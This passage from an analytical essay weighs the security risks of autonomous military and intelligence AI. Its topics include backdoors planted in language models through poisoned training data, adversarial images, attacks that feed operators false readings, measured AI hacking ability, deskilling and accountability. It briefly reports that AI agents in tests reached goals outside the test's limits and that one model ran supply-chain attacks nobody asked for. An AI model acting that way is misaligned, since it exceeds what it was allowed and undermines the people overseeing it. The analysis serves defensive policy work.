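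The study doesn't show that 250 documents would be enough to turn a weapon against its owner. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether more complicated ones, such as harmful actions by an AI agent in a particular situation, would need more examples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in early training would survive later safety training. In another of their experiments, further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. The models were small by current standards. They also all processed text, so the result may not apply to software that recognises vehicles.

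Defenders also have an advantage because the attacker must choose the poisoned examples in advance, and the defender can then inspect both the data and the finished model. An army that trains a small recognition model on its own photographs can inspect all of them, but nobody can read all the training data of a general-purpose model trained on the public web. The enemy can still influence the army's photographs by choosing what to leave in view.

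### Bribes, blackmail and impostors

The argument for removing people from these systems has two premises. The first is that many breaches happen through a person, and the second is that removing that person prevents such breaches without creating an equally serious vulnerability.

Some attacks that work on people do not work on machines. In August 2023 a Russian pilot, Maksim Kuzminov, flew his Mi-8 helicopter to Ukraine after secret talks with its military intelligence service, which had offered a reward of $500,000. A drone cannot be bribed or swayed by threats to a family. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million to thieves after a video call with AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues. The employee had suspected the first message, but the familiar faces on the call were reassuring. Fake faces would not have affected a payment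 system that required a valid signature.

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the largest regular count of breaches, also seems to support the argument. People contributed to 62 percent of the breaches it counted, according to eSecurity Planet's *2026 Verizon DBIR*, and to about 60 percent a year earlier, according to Security Management's *Verizon 2025 DBIR* (2025).

The 62 percent figure covers every breach in which a person played a part at some stage, including those that used a stolen password, not just breaches that began with a human mistake. In the 2025 edition, as DomainTools reproduces it, misuse of passwords and other credentials was the largest part of the human element, at 32 percent, compared with 14 percent for errors. An autonomous system also needs credentials to log in to other computers, and an intruder can steal them.

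Verizon's figures on how breaches begin are less favourable to autonomy. In the 2026 edition of its breach report, 31 percent of breaches started with a software flaw and 13 percent with misused credentials. Software flaws were the most common starting point for the first time in the report's 19 years (Verizon, 2026). Suppliers and other outside companies played a part in 48 percent of breaches, up from 30 percent in the 2025 edition and 15 percent in the 2024 edition. If attackers are shifting from people to software and suppliers, a state that replaces people with purchased software becomes more exposed to the kinds of attack that are growing.

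These figures concern data breaches, mostly at civilian organisations, so they are weak evidence about weapons. Even if they applied directly, and autonomy prevented half of the breaches that involve people without causing new ones, 69 out of 100 breaches would remain.

### Noticing that something is wrong

Critics of full autonomy answer that the people it removes can also detect breaches. An officer ordered to shell the army's own headquarters would call to check the order, and an analyst would reject a report that identifies a turtle as a rifle. If no one checks the input before the system acts, a successful deception leads directly to an attack.

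Suppose an opponent tries ten deceptions, each with a 20 percent chance of fooling the machine. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent. If a person reviews each action and notices 70 percent of the deceptions that fooled the machine, the chance falls to 46 percent. However, an opponent who knows about the reviewer will prepare deceptions to fool both. People are usually fooled by a consistent story rather than a strange pattern of pixels. In 1944 the Allies used dummy tanks, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German commanders that the main landing in France would come at Calais.

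Danks recommends keeping people in or on the loop because tricks that fool image software rarely fool people. Danks also recognizes that this can fail because intelligence systems process far more images and signals than people can look at. A commander may therefore approve a strike that would be sensible if the picture were true, when no person has checked it and it is false. Requiring the system to show its evidence would help, though it might reduce performance. However, some sensors now filter their own data and pass on only what looks unusual, so the original image may be gone by the time anyone has doubts.

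Operators who watch a system closely can still miss a breach if the attacker controls what they see. Stuxnet, the malware that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010, showed the plant's operators recordings of normal readings while the machines were failing.

Autonomous weapons also make breaches harder to notice, regardless of the opponent's skill. In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Vignard asks how operators would know that a weapon out of radio contact had not been compromised. Vignard adds that operators who are used to clever and surprising moves from a machine can no longer treat surprising behaviour as a possible sign of tampering.

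A weapon that stays out for weeks also gives an opponent longer to find a flaw and its owner few chances to repair it. If an opponent has a 1 percent chance each day of finding a way in, the chance of a breach is about 3 percent for a drone on a three-day mission and about 60 percent for a weapon that waits on the seabed for 90 days. Vignard asks whether the owner of such a weapon could repair it remotely, recall it or at least shut it down. Any of these would require a communications link, which an opponent could attack.

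A state can keep human judgment in the system while limiting what an opponent gains by corrupting the person who exercises it. If an officer can veto strikes but not start them, an opponent who bribes the officer can block strikes but cannot direct one at the army's own troops. This arrangement suits planned strikes better than the defence of a ship, where a bribed officer could veto defensive fire and allow the ship to be sunk.

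### A hundred people and a hundred copies

Suppose 100 operators each fail on 1 percent of days, independently. On average, one fails per day. The chance that five or more fail on the same day is about 0.3 percent, and the chance that all 100 do is 1 in 10^200. Now suppose 100 identical systems share a flaw, and something triggers it on 1 percent of days. The average is still one failure per day, but all 100 systems fail together on those days and none fail on the others.

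This is a common-mode failure, like those of the Viasat modems and the Hezbollah pagers. A force of 100 operators can cope more easily with one absence every day than with losing all 100 operators one day in every 100, even though the average loss is the same.

The comparison gets worse if an opponent discovers the trigger. It occurs by chance 1 percent of the time, but an opponent can wait to use it until the morning of an invasion, when the probability of failure may be close to 100 percent. Human operators are vulnerable too, but bribing 100 of them requires approaching 100 people, any of whom might report the attempt.

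Supporters of autonomy can fairly object that human operators are not fully independent either, because they learn the same doctrine, read the same intelligence summary and obey the same headquarters. If a forged report deceives the headquarters, all 100 may act on it. People are probably more independent than identical software, but no one has measured how independent they are.

### Varied designs

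One possible remedy is to field several designs, so that a flaw in one leaves the others working. In a hypothetical mission that needs at least 60 of 100 machines, each design has its own flaw, which is triggered 1 percent of the time.

| Designs | Chance that at least one design fails | Chance that fewer than 60 machines still work | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with 100 machines | 1% | 1% | 1% |
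| 2, with 50 each | 2% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 3, with 33 or 34 each | 3% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| 4, with 25 each | 4% | 0.06% | 0.000001% |

Two designs are worse than one for this mission, because a flaw in either would leave only 50 machines, which is too few. A third design makes failure far less likely, but a fourth adds nothing, since flaws in any two designs would then leave at most 50. The right number of designs depends on how many machines the force can lose and still complete the mission.

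Using several designs also gives an opponent more places to look for a flaw. That added risk is worth accepting if the main danger is losing the whole force. But where the danger is an opponent taking over even one weapon, as with nuclear missiles, four designs roughly quadruple the risk, and a single design that the state defends with all its effort may be safer.

The table also optimistically assumes that different designs have unrelated flaws. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two universities separately write 27 versions of the same program, then ran each version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their flaws were unrelated, apparently because people find the same parts of a problem difficult. Similarly, Christian Szegedy and colleagues found in 2013 that images altered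 to fool one neural network often fool others with a different structure or different training data. If three manufacturers adapt the same open-source model, their drones may share a backdoor even if they look different.

Using several designs is expensive because each needs its own spare parts, training, updates and tests. If one design needs 60,000 clean runs to show that it stays in scope, four need 240,000. Vignard adds that systems from different suppliers may behave unpredictably when they meet and, in the worst case, fire on each other. Common standards reduce that danger but make the designs more alike.

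Less expensive measures can limit some of the damage from a breach. An army can give each drone its own key, so that an enemy who captures one can't use its key to command the rest. It can also install each update on 5 percent of its machines a week before the others. This would limit the damage from an update that an opponent had tampered with, if the damage appeared within the week. But if the update fixed a flaw the enemy was already using, the delay would leave 95 percent of the machines unprotected for that week.

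### Audits of American weapons

GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) is the best public evidence on how well real weapons resist intrusion. GAO reviewed Pentagon tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. Testers found that nearly all of them had flaws that could cause a mission to fail. A two-person team got into one system in an hour and took full control of it in a day. Another team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, though a Pentagon official pointed out that whether a password takes seconds or days to guess makes little difference against an enemy who can spend months.

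These weapons had human operators, who often failed to notice the attacks. One test team worked for several weeks undetected. Another deliberately made its presence obvious and still went unnoticed. When testers forced a system to restart, its operators suspected nothing, because unexplained crashes were normal. In one case the intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so the operators had stopped paying attention to it.

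The audit weakens the case for giving software in weapons more authority, because it shows that the software was easy to take over. It also weakens the case for relying on human operators, who added little protection, at least when nobody had trained them to look for an attack. An automatic response to the intrusion alarm would have been faster than a bored operator, but because the alarm was always red, it would have constantly shut the weapon down.

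Weapons can receive signals through radio and radar receivers even without a direct internet connection. Officials on many of the programmes nevertheless told GAO that their weapons were secure, and some noted that the weapons usually had no such connection. One programme had fixed only 1 of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment by the time of its next test. The tests probably understated the problem, since most lasted days or weeks and imitated attackers of low to moderate skill. However, the weapons were still under development, and their makers may have repaired some of the flaws before delivery.

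The Pentagon has improved since then, but it is hard to say by how much. *DoD's Operational Test & Evaluation Report Assesses Pentagon's Cybersecurity Posture* (Edwards, 2019) reports that the Pentagon's test teams found networks harder to break into in fiscal year 2018, but thought opponents were improving at least as fast. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2021) found more testing and better guidance, but three of the five weapon contracts it examined had contained no cybersecurity requirements when the Pentagon awarded them. The Army issued guidance on such requirements in 2022. As of May 2026, the Navy expected to finish its own by the end of fiscal year 2028.

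In June 2026 GAO found that staff cuts since May 2025 had limited how widely and deeply the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, could oversee weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, often outside their expertise, and that they lacked knowledge in areas including electronic warfare. Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* stresses that this is a risk, and that GAO did not identify any weapon that reached troops with a hidden flaw because of the reduced oversight. DOT&E has also said that it lacks the data to judge how well Cyber Command's network of systems would hold up under attack.

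A state that removes operators relies more on testing weapons before they enter service. These audits are therefore a stronger argument against fielding fully autonomous weapons soon than against ever fielding them.

### AI attackers and defenders

Unlike GAO's human testers, who had limited time, an AI attacker can work on many systems at once, and its skill is growing quickly. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures that skill by the time a human expert would need for the hacking tasks a model can complete. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of tasks the best models could complete 80 percent of the time was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, or about a sixfold increase in a year. Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then exceeded that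 trend.

AISI also lets models attack simulated networks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulation, in 3 of 10 attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes that simulation as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, software that runs physical machinery. Such a system resembles a weapon more closely than an office network does. An attacker who succeeds 30 percent of the time has a 97 percent chance of at least one success in ten attempts.

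Real weapons would be harder targets. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them, which may be the hardest part of attacking a drone. A failed attempt on a real system might also alert its owner, so an attacker would be unlikely to get ten attempts. AISI says that its results don't show how models would do against defended systems. It also doesn't treat the doubling time as a forecast, because its tests were becoming too easy to measure the newest models. But the results are already old. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, has since run simulated supply-chain attacks that nobody had asked for.

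Rapid progress is a particular problem for weapons because armies repair them slowly. GAO found that some deployed systems could receive repairs only when they returned to certain locations. If a weapon goes a year between updates and the February trend continues, attackers will be able to complete tasks six times as long at the end of that year as at the start.

AI can also help defenders find flaws before an opponent does. In 2016 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest in which machines found and repaired flaws within seconds, without human help. The winning team later received a contract to look for flaws in military software. AISI reports that defenders have become significantly better at finding flaws with recent models. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, is building an AI-powered national cyber defence, although it may take five years, according to ITPro's *AI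 is getting better at security*.

Whether the attacker or the defender gains more from AI depends partly on who looks for flaws first and partly on who repairs them. Suppose a weapon's software has 100 flaws, and an attacker has a 2 percent chance of finding each one in a month. The attacker then has an 87 percent chance of finding at least one. If the defender's AI finds 90 of the flaws and engineers repair them, that chance falls to 18 percent. If the attacker's AI then improves enough to have a 10 percent chance of finding each remaining flaw, the overall chance rises to 65 percent. If engineers repair only 1 in 20 of the flaws found, as in the programme that GAO described, finding 90 barely reduces the attacker's chance of success.

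The defender has the source code and design documents, and can test the weapon before an enemy sees it. These large advantages help most with narrow weapons that run short programs, which a defender might search almost completely for flaws. A general-purpose model can't be searched in the same way, because its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody can read line by line.

Letting the AI defender act without approval would save time when an intrusion spreads quickly. But a defender that can rewrite a weapon's software is a valuable target, because an opponent who took it over could also control the weapon. An opponent might also trick it into disconnecting a healthy radar during a raid. A state can limit the danger by dividing the defender's powers. For example, the AI could immediately block a suspicious update and restore the previous version without approval, but two maintainers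 would have to check any new software separately before it was installed across the force.

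## Loss of capability

A state that discovers a breach in an autonomous system may have to switch it off and have people do the work instead. Full autonomy can leave the state without people who are able to do it, because people lose skills they stop using. The machines may lack some abilities of the people they replaced, such as winning the trust of a foreign official. The state also comes to depend on a system that can break down, and often on a supplier that can change or withdraw it.

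### The ironies of automation

The classic account of how operators lose skill is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which is mainly about people running industrial plants. Designers often consider operators unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. Operators are left with the tasks the designers could not automate, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

Bainbridge argues that when a machine does the routine work, the operator stops practising, and both skill and memory decline. But the operator takes over only when something is wrong and the job is harder than usual, so they need more skill than before and have less. On the coast road, an analyst who used to judge fifty images a shift, most of them easy, might now see only the three that the software could not handle, without the easy images that had taught the analyst what an ordinary farm trailer looks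 like.

Operators also need time to find out what is going on. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An analyst who suddenly has to take over from a failed warning system won't know which units moved that week.

The decline in operators' skills may not show for years. The first people to supervise an automated plant used to run it by hand, and Bainbridge thought they were relying on skills that their successors would never acquire. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

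A supporter of full autonomy can reply that loss of skill is a problem only for half-automated systems, because a fully automated one never needs a person to take over. That argument works for a ship's gun. Bainbridge accepted that a failure lasting seconds needs an automatic response, and added that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they can't provide a reliable response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. But an intelligence system can be out of action for weeks, and the government will still need people who can find out what its neighbour is doing.

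### Pilots

Airline pilots have used automation for decades. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, but only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They could still fly by hand from basic instruments, straying off course on only 1 of 48 assigned courses during the arrival.

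The pilots did worse at the mental tasks that automation normally does for them. Casner and colleagues had them navigate without the flight computer, which none of them practised doing, and secretly disabled the warnings that identify failed instruments. In the navigation test, pilots missed 5 of 32 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, and those misses averaged nearly 4,700 feet. Performance on the mental tasks was also related to how often pilots' minds wandered while the automation was on. The researchers cite a 1971 experiment with a similar result, in which trained pilots who stopped flying for four months kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost much of their skill at procedures and mental calculation.

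In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did. This is compatible with Casner and colleagues' finding about hand-eye skill, because they counted only large errors, while the later study measured average deviation from the correct path. People can lose precision in a skill well before they make dangerous mistakes. Both studies tested pilots at one point in time, so neither measured how much skill any individual had lost.

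People may avoid practising manual skills even where employers allow it. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), pilots avoid flying by hand because they don't want to trigger alerts in flight-monitoring software. An intelligence agency that scored its analysts on speed could similarly discourage them from working without automation.

### Doctors

The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced software to mark suspicious growths on the screen. The doctors then used it on some days but not others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software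 arrived with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The share in which the doctor found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

These doctors may have become used to waiting for the software to mark an adenoma. They had almost 28 years' experience on average, so they are unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise one in three months. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may mainly have missed less serious ones.

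The comparison was also not randomised. Patients in the second period were slightly younger and more of them were men, though the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the result. In *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez also concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting such effects are.

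A Norwegian trial, reported in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. It covered 5,013 examinations by 13 doctors before, during and after a period with similar software. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before the period and 27.2 percent after it. The rate fell for three of them and rose for the other three. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with the software and was 36.3 percent afterwards. The difference between before and after almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctor had done each examination.

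The trial does not rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one, because its confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall of about 5 percentage points, to about 23 percent. The studies also measured different situations, as Pedersen and colleagues point out. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. If both results are right, people do worse when they suddenly have to work without a tool they have been using, and recover once they get used to working without it.

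### From cockpits and clinics to intelligence work

The pilots who stopped flying for four months are a better comparison for analysts than the doctors in the Polish and Norwegian studies, because full autonomy would take analysts off the work altogether, while the doctors went on examining patients throughout. The pilots lost the kind of skill that analysts use most. The two studies of doctors are still relevant to how a system might be lost. A warning system that failed overnight would put its analysts in the position of the Polish doctors, and a supplier that withdrew a model for a year would put them closer to the position of the Norwegians.

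The tasks differ too. Finding a growth on a screen is similar to finding a launcher in drone video, so the medical results probably apply to some extent to image analysts. Judging whether an army is preparing to invade is less like either medicine or flying. A pilot who drifts off course sees it on the instruments within seconds, but an analyst may wait months to learn whether a judgment was right, and so may not notice a decline in skill. Analysts' knowledge also goes out of date, because a neighbouring army gets new generals, radios and habits, while a runway approach stays much the same for years. An analyst who returns after two years has to learn what changed, even if they have forgotten nothing.

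Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the US National Defense University, argue that military staff question a system less as it proves fast and consistent, until they give its reasoning as much weight as their own or more. This fits the view that a change in attention explains the Polish result, but the essay offers no measurements. An intelligence unit would therefore not necessarily lose the same six points as the Polish clinics. Some loss is more believable than a loss of that particular size, and it should be greatest in skills that people stop using completely.

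Practice is the obvious remedy. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or practice on a simulator where that was impractical. An agency could have analysts work one day a week without the system, or give them old cases whose outcomes they don't know. This wouldn't prepare them for unforeseen faults, which nobody can simulate.

### Recruiting sources, reading intentions and improvising

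Critics of automation also say that some intelligence work needs a human. The usual example is the case officer, who recruits foreigners with access to secrets and manages them as sources. *The Digital Case Officer* presents both sides of the argument. It is a report by the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank that held workshops with former intelligence officers and AI companies.

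SCSP says that persuading someone to betray their country is a psychological process "that an algorithm cannot perform". A few pages later it describes AI systems that choose a target, invent a persona, build trust over months of conversation and make the recruitment pitch. It doesn't reconcile the two claims, and offers no trial evidence for either. It recommends that machines handle the search and the first contacts, and that a person make the final decision to recruit.

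A common argument for keeping case officers shows only that a state needs human sources, not that humans must recruit them. SCSP says that technology can observe what an adversary does, but that only human sources can reliably reveal what it intends. If so, a state needs someone who hears the adversary's leaders talk, but a machine might be able to recruit that person. Officers already approach people under false names, and a lonely official may confide in a machine without knowing it is one.

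An AI system that recruits agents may also expose them, because it approaches many more people than a case officer would. Suppose an officer cultivates 10 people and recruits 2, while an AI system cultivates 300 and recruits 3. If one target in twenty reports the approach to their own security service, the officer is reported on average once every two rounds of recruiting, and the AI system 15 times per round. By comparing those 15 conversations, the service could learn to recognise the system's methods and find the three people it recruited.

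Some of the work also has to be done in person. Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer who became one of the CIA's most valuable sources, first approached an American at a Moscow petrol station in 1977. A system that searches the internet for discontented engineers would not have met him there. CIA officers nearly lost him too, because they feared a trap and turned him away several times. SCSP adds that cameras and phone records now make such meetings far more dangerous, which strengthens the case for remote contact, though that leaves records too.

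People are probably not good at reading intentions face to face. A 2006 meta-analysis of lie-detection experiments by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo found that people correctly told lies from truths about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A machine wouldn't have to be very accurate to match that. Forecasting bots have already come close to skilled human forecasters on public questions. A state without case officers would lose secret evidence about intentions more than a special talent for interpreting it.

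Critics of full autonomy now find it harder to argue that machines cannot improvise. In June 1944, American troops landed about two kilometres from their planned position on Utah Beach, and Brigadier General Theodore Roosevelt Jr. decided to attack from where they were. A machine could probably have worked out new routes faster, but Roosevelt also knew the purpose of the landing and what he was entitled to change. The AI agents that British testers examined in 2026 found many new ways to reach a goal, some of them outside the limits of the test, but did not reliably judge which changes of plan their superiors would accept.

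For now, the best reason to keep people in intelligence work is that nobody has shown machines can do all of it, and a service that dismissed its case officers could not quickly replace the trust they had built with their sources.

### Depending on a supplier

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) lists ways a supplier can affect military decisions without giving an order, even without bad intentions. The supplier can build refusals into a model, change the model in an update, suspend the service, or raise its price. Staff may also come to expect only what the dominant model can do.

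Replacing a model can do harm even if the new version is just as accurate overall. Suppose a model misidentifies 5 percent of vehicles, mostly launchers under camouflage nets, and the force using it has learned to send a second drone wherever it sees a net. The replacement also misidentifies 5 percent, but it handles nets well and mistakes cement mixers for launchers. Until somebody notices the change, the force will bomb cement mixers and keep sending second drones to nets, where they are no longer needed.

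Wei and Shu propose that the state own the software around the model, including the rules, the records and the authority to act, and treat the model as a replaceable part. The state could then refuse an update, return to an earlier version or switch suppliers. For any system, they would ask whether the mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. This is a sensible question to put in a contract, but their paper is conceptual and has no data on how long a switch takes. A new model needs new tests, so an army that wants 60,000 clean runs before trusting a model can't replace one quickly. Their design also requires a person to authorise every consequential action, so a fully autonomous system could use only part of it.

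Keeping a copy of the model on government computers protects the state from suddenly losing access, but without the supplier's help the copy gets no repairs and its information becomes outdated. The customer can also withdraw. In the dispute over Anthropic's restrictions, the Pentagon ordered its staff to stop using the company's products within 180 days. Owning the model would not help if an opponent disabled the computers it runs on, so some armed forces keep a fallback that needs no computer.

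### Navigating by the stars

For centuries, naval officers found their position by measuring the height of stars above the horizon with a sextant. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching this after satellite navigation made it seem unnecessary, then resumed with a short introduction in 2015, partly because an opponent might attack the satellites or their signals.

The sextant is a poor substitute for a satellite receiver. It needs a clear sky and a visible horizon, and even a skilled navigator may be off by a mile or two, which is accurate enough to cross an ocean but not to aim a missile. However, nobody can jam a sextant remotely, and it shares no software with the system it replaces. A short introduction won't make an officer skilled, and the pilot studies suggest that the officer will forget the calculations without practice at sea. But offering the introduction keeps instructors, tables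 and sextants in the navy, so that others could learn faster in an emergency.

People often lose skills without harm, and an army that trained every recruit in all the skills of 1950 would have little time for anything else. Most drivers, for example, can't navigate by the stars, but their phones seldom fail, and when one does, they lose only a few minutes and can ask someone the way. The loss is more dangerous for a warship's crew, because the ship's navigation receiver is most likely to fail in a war, when the failure could lead to the loss of the ship and the crew can't go ashore for training.

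Whether a lost skill matters therefore depends on how likely the system is to fail when needed, what the failure costs, and how long retraining takes. If p is the yearly chance of a failure, d the damage per month while nobody can do the work, and m the number of months until either the system returns or people have retrained, whichever comes first, the expected loss per year is

p × d × m.

Keeping the skill is worthwhile if it costs less than the loss it would prevent. The formula treats damage as steady, which is reasonable for a slow decline in knowledge but not for an invasion, where most of the damage may come from a single missed warning.

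### From 200 analysts to 10

Suppose an agency automates its invasion-warning unit and plans to cut the staff from 200 to 10. It will keep the system either way, but must decide how many analysts to retain for when the system is down. During an outage, 200 well-practiced analysts would warn of 70 percent of invasions, 40 covering the most important evidence would warn of 50 percent, and 10 would warn of 20 percent. No outage lasts long enough for anyone to retrain. Each analyst costs $200,000 a year, and an invasion without warning does $50 billion more damage than one with warning.

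If the neighbour invades once in 20 years and the system is down at random 5 percent of the time, the yearly probability of an invasion during a failure is 0.25 percent. Increasing the staff from 10 to 40 raises the chance of warning by 30 percentage points, which is worth 0.25 percent × 30 percent × $50 billion, or $37.5 million a year. The other rows are calculated the same way.

| Invasions | System down | Value of keeping 40 instead of 10 (cost $6m a year) | Value of keeping 200 instead of 40 (cost $32m a year) | Best of the three sizes |
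|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 years | 5% of the time, by chance | $37.5m | $25m | 40 |
| Once in 100 years | 5% of the time, by chance | $7.5m | $5m | 40 |
| Once in 20 years | In 20% of invasions, because the opponent disables it | $150m | $100m | 200 |
| Once in 100 years | In 20% of invasions, because the opponent disables it | $30m | $20m | 40 |

In this example, cutting to 10 analysts is never the best choice, and keeping all 200 usually isn't either. The figures are invented, and a country with friendly neighbours could reasonably cut further. If invasions came once in 200 years and the system failed only by chance, the 30 extra analysts would cost $6 million a year and prevent $3.75 million of damage. The most important factor is whether the opponent can choose when the system fails.

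If a failure lasts years, the time needed to rebuild matters more. Suppose each experienced analyst can train three newcomers in 18 months. Ten analysts become 40 after 18 months and 160 after three years, so they don't reach 200 until four and a half years have passed. A unit that starts with 40 reaches 200 within three years. In both cases, training leaves the experienced analysts less time to watch the neighbour's army. Ten people are also too few to have two who can handle each language and kind of evidence, so a single resignation could leave nobody who can read the intercepts from one region.

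The table's figures apply only if the analysts stay in practice, however many the agency keeps. Forty analysts who spend their days monitoring the system may soon perform like a much smaller team. The first years will probably also look better than the later ones, because the ten people the agency keeps today learned the job by doing it. By the time they retire, the agency may have nobody who has ever written a warning without the system.

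## Accountability

If an agency no longer has anyone who can write an intelligence warning, nobody there can explain to an inquiry why a warning was wrong. When people carry out a mistaken strike, investigators can ask the analyst, the lawyer and the approving officer what they saw and why they acted, and a court can punish any of them who broke the law. If a fully autonomous system makes the mistake, only the commander, the system's developers and testers, and the state can be held accountable.

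### Four kinds of accountability

"Accountability" can mean explaining what happened, deciding who deserves moral blame, convicting someone of a crime, or compensating the victims. The same event can have a different outcome under each meaning. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a building that the Taliban had seized, and chose the hospital because it seemed to fit the description.

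| Kind | What someone has to establish | Outcome for Kunduz |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | What happened and why | The military published a long, partly censored report |
| Moral blame | A person acted badly and could have acted better | The military disciplined 16 people |
| Criminal liability | A person broke a criminal law with the state of mind it requires | No criminal charges, because investigators found that the crew did not know the building was a hospital |
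| Compensation | The state caused the harm | The United States paid $6,000 for each person killed |

An inquiry can also aim to explain an event without blaming anyone. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. According to IBTimes UK's *Army Inquiry Recommends No Disciplinary Action Over US Soldiers' Deaths in Kuwait*, an official said the Army had examined the facts of the attack and that identifying misconduct would have required a different type of inquiry. Survivors who wanted to know which general had ignored their warnings were asking for blame as well as an explanation.

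### The rules of war

Three rules of war largely determine whether an attack is lawful. Distinction requires attackers to attack only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and to call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. These rules already apply to autonomous weapons, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explains.

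Courts judge an attack by what the commander knew, or could reasonably have found out, at the time. Killing civilians through an honest mistake may therefore be lawful if the attackers took every feasible precaution. Even when an attack is unlawful, convicting someone of a war crime usually requires proof of intent or, in some courts, recklessness (knowingly taking an unjustified risk).

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a court can also convict a commander who knew or should have known that subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine is a poor fit for machines because it requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and a drone has no intent, so it cannot commit one. A prosecutor would instead have to show that the commander's own decision to use the drone was criminal.

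### The responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it is unfair to hold any person responsible, because none controlled or foresaw it. Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), and Robert Sparrow applied it to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Their shared argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a harm only if they could have foreseen and controlled it.
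2. A machine that learns or chooses its own actions can cause harm that neither its makers nor its users could foresee or control.
3. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for some of the harm such machines cause.

Matthias, writing about learning machines in general, thought that society would have to give them up or accept a gap in responsibility for what they do. Sparrow went further and argued that it is wrong to send such machines to war at all, because in a just war someone must be answerable for each death.

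Sparrow imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could make such choices. The commander didn't order the attack and couldn't have predicted it. Punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compared such machines to child soldiers, who can choose whom to shoot but are not fully responsible for their choices.

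Hardly anyone disputes that today's machines cannot bear responsibility. The premise about foresight is weaker, because people can foresee a kind of harm without foreseeing the particular case. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make this point about AI agents in general in *Law at the Speed of AI*. In negligence law, they argue, the kind of harm must be foreseeable, but the precise way it comes about need not be. Published incidents have shown that agents sometimes exceed their instructions, so anyone who deploys one should expect this. They conclude that an agent's unpredictability is no excuse, because it is part of the known risk.

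The argument concerns civil liability, so it cannot show that a commander has committed a crime, and much of it relies on Australian and English cases about companies and injured individuals. But the moral version is convincing. A commander who sends out a weapon knowing that it sometimes attacks the wrong building has risked other people's lives and should have to justify it.

Sparrow could reply that this makes blame a matter of luck. Suppose two commanders release identical weapons under the same conditions, and only one hits a clinic. It seems unfair to condemn one commander and promote the other. The best answer is to judge both on the decision to release the weapon, which was equally good or bad in each case. Both are then still responsible for the risk they took, though not for the particular deaths.

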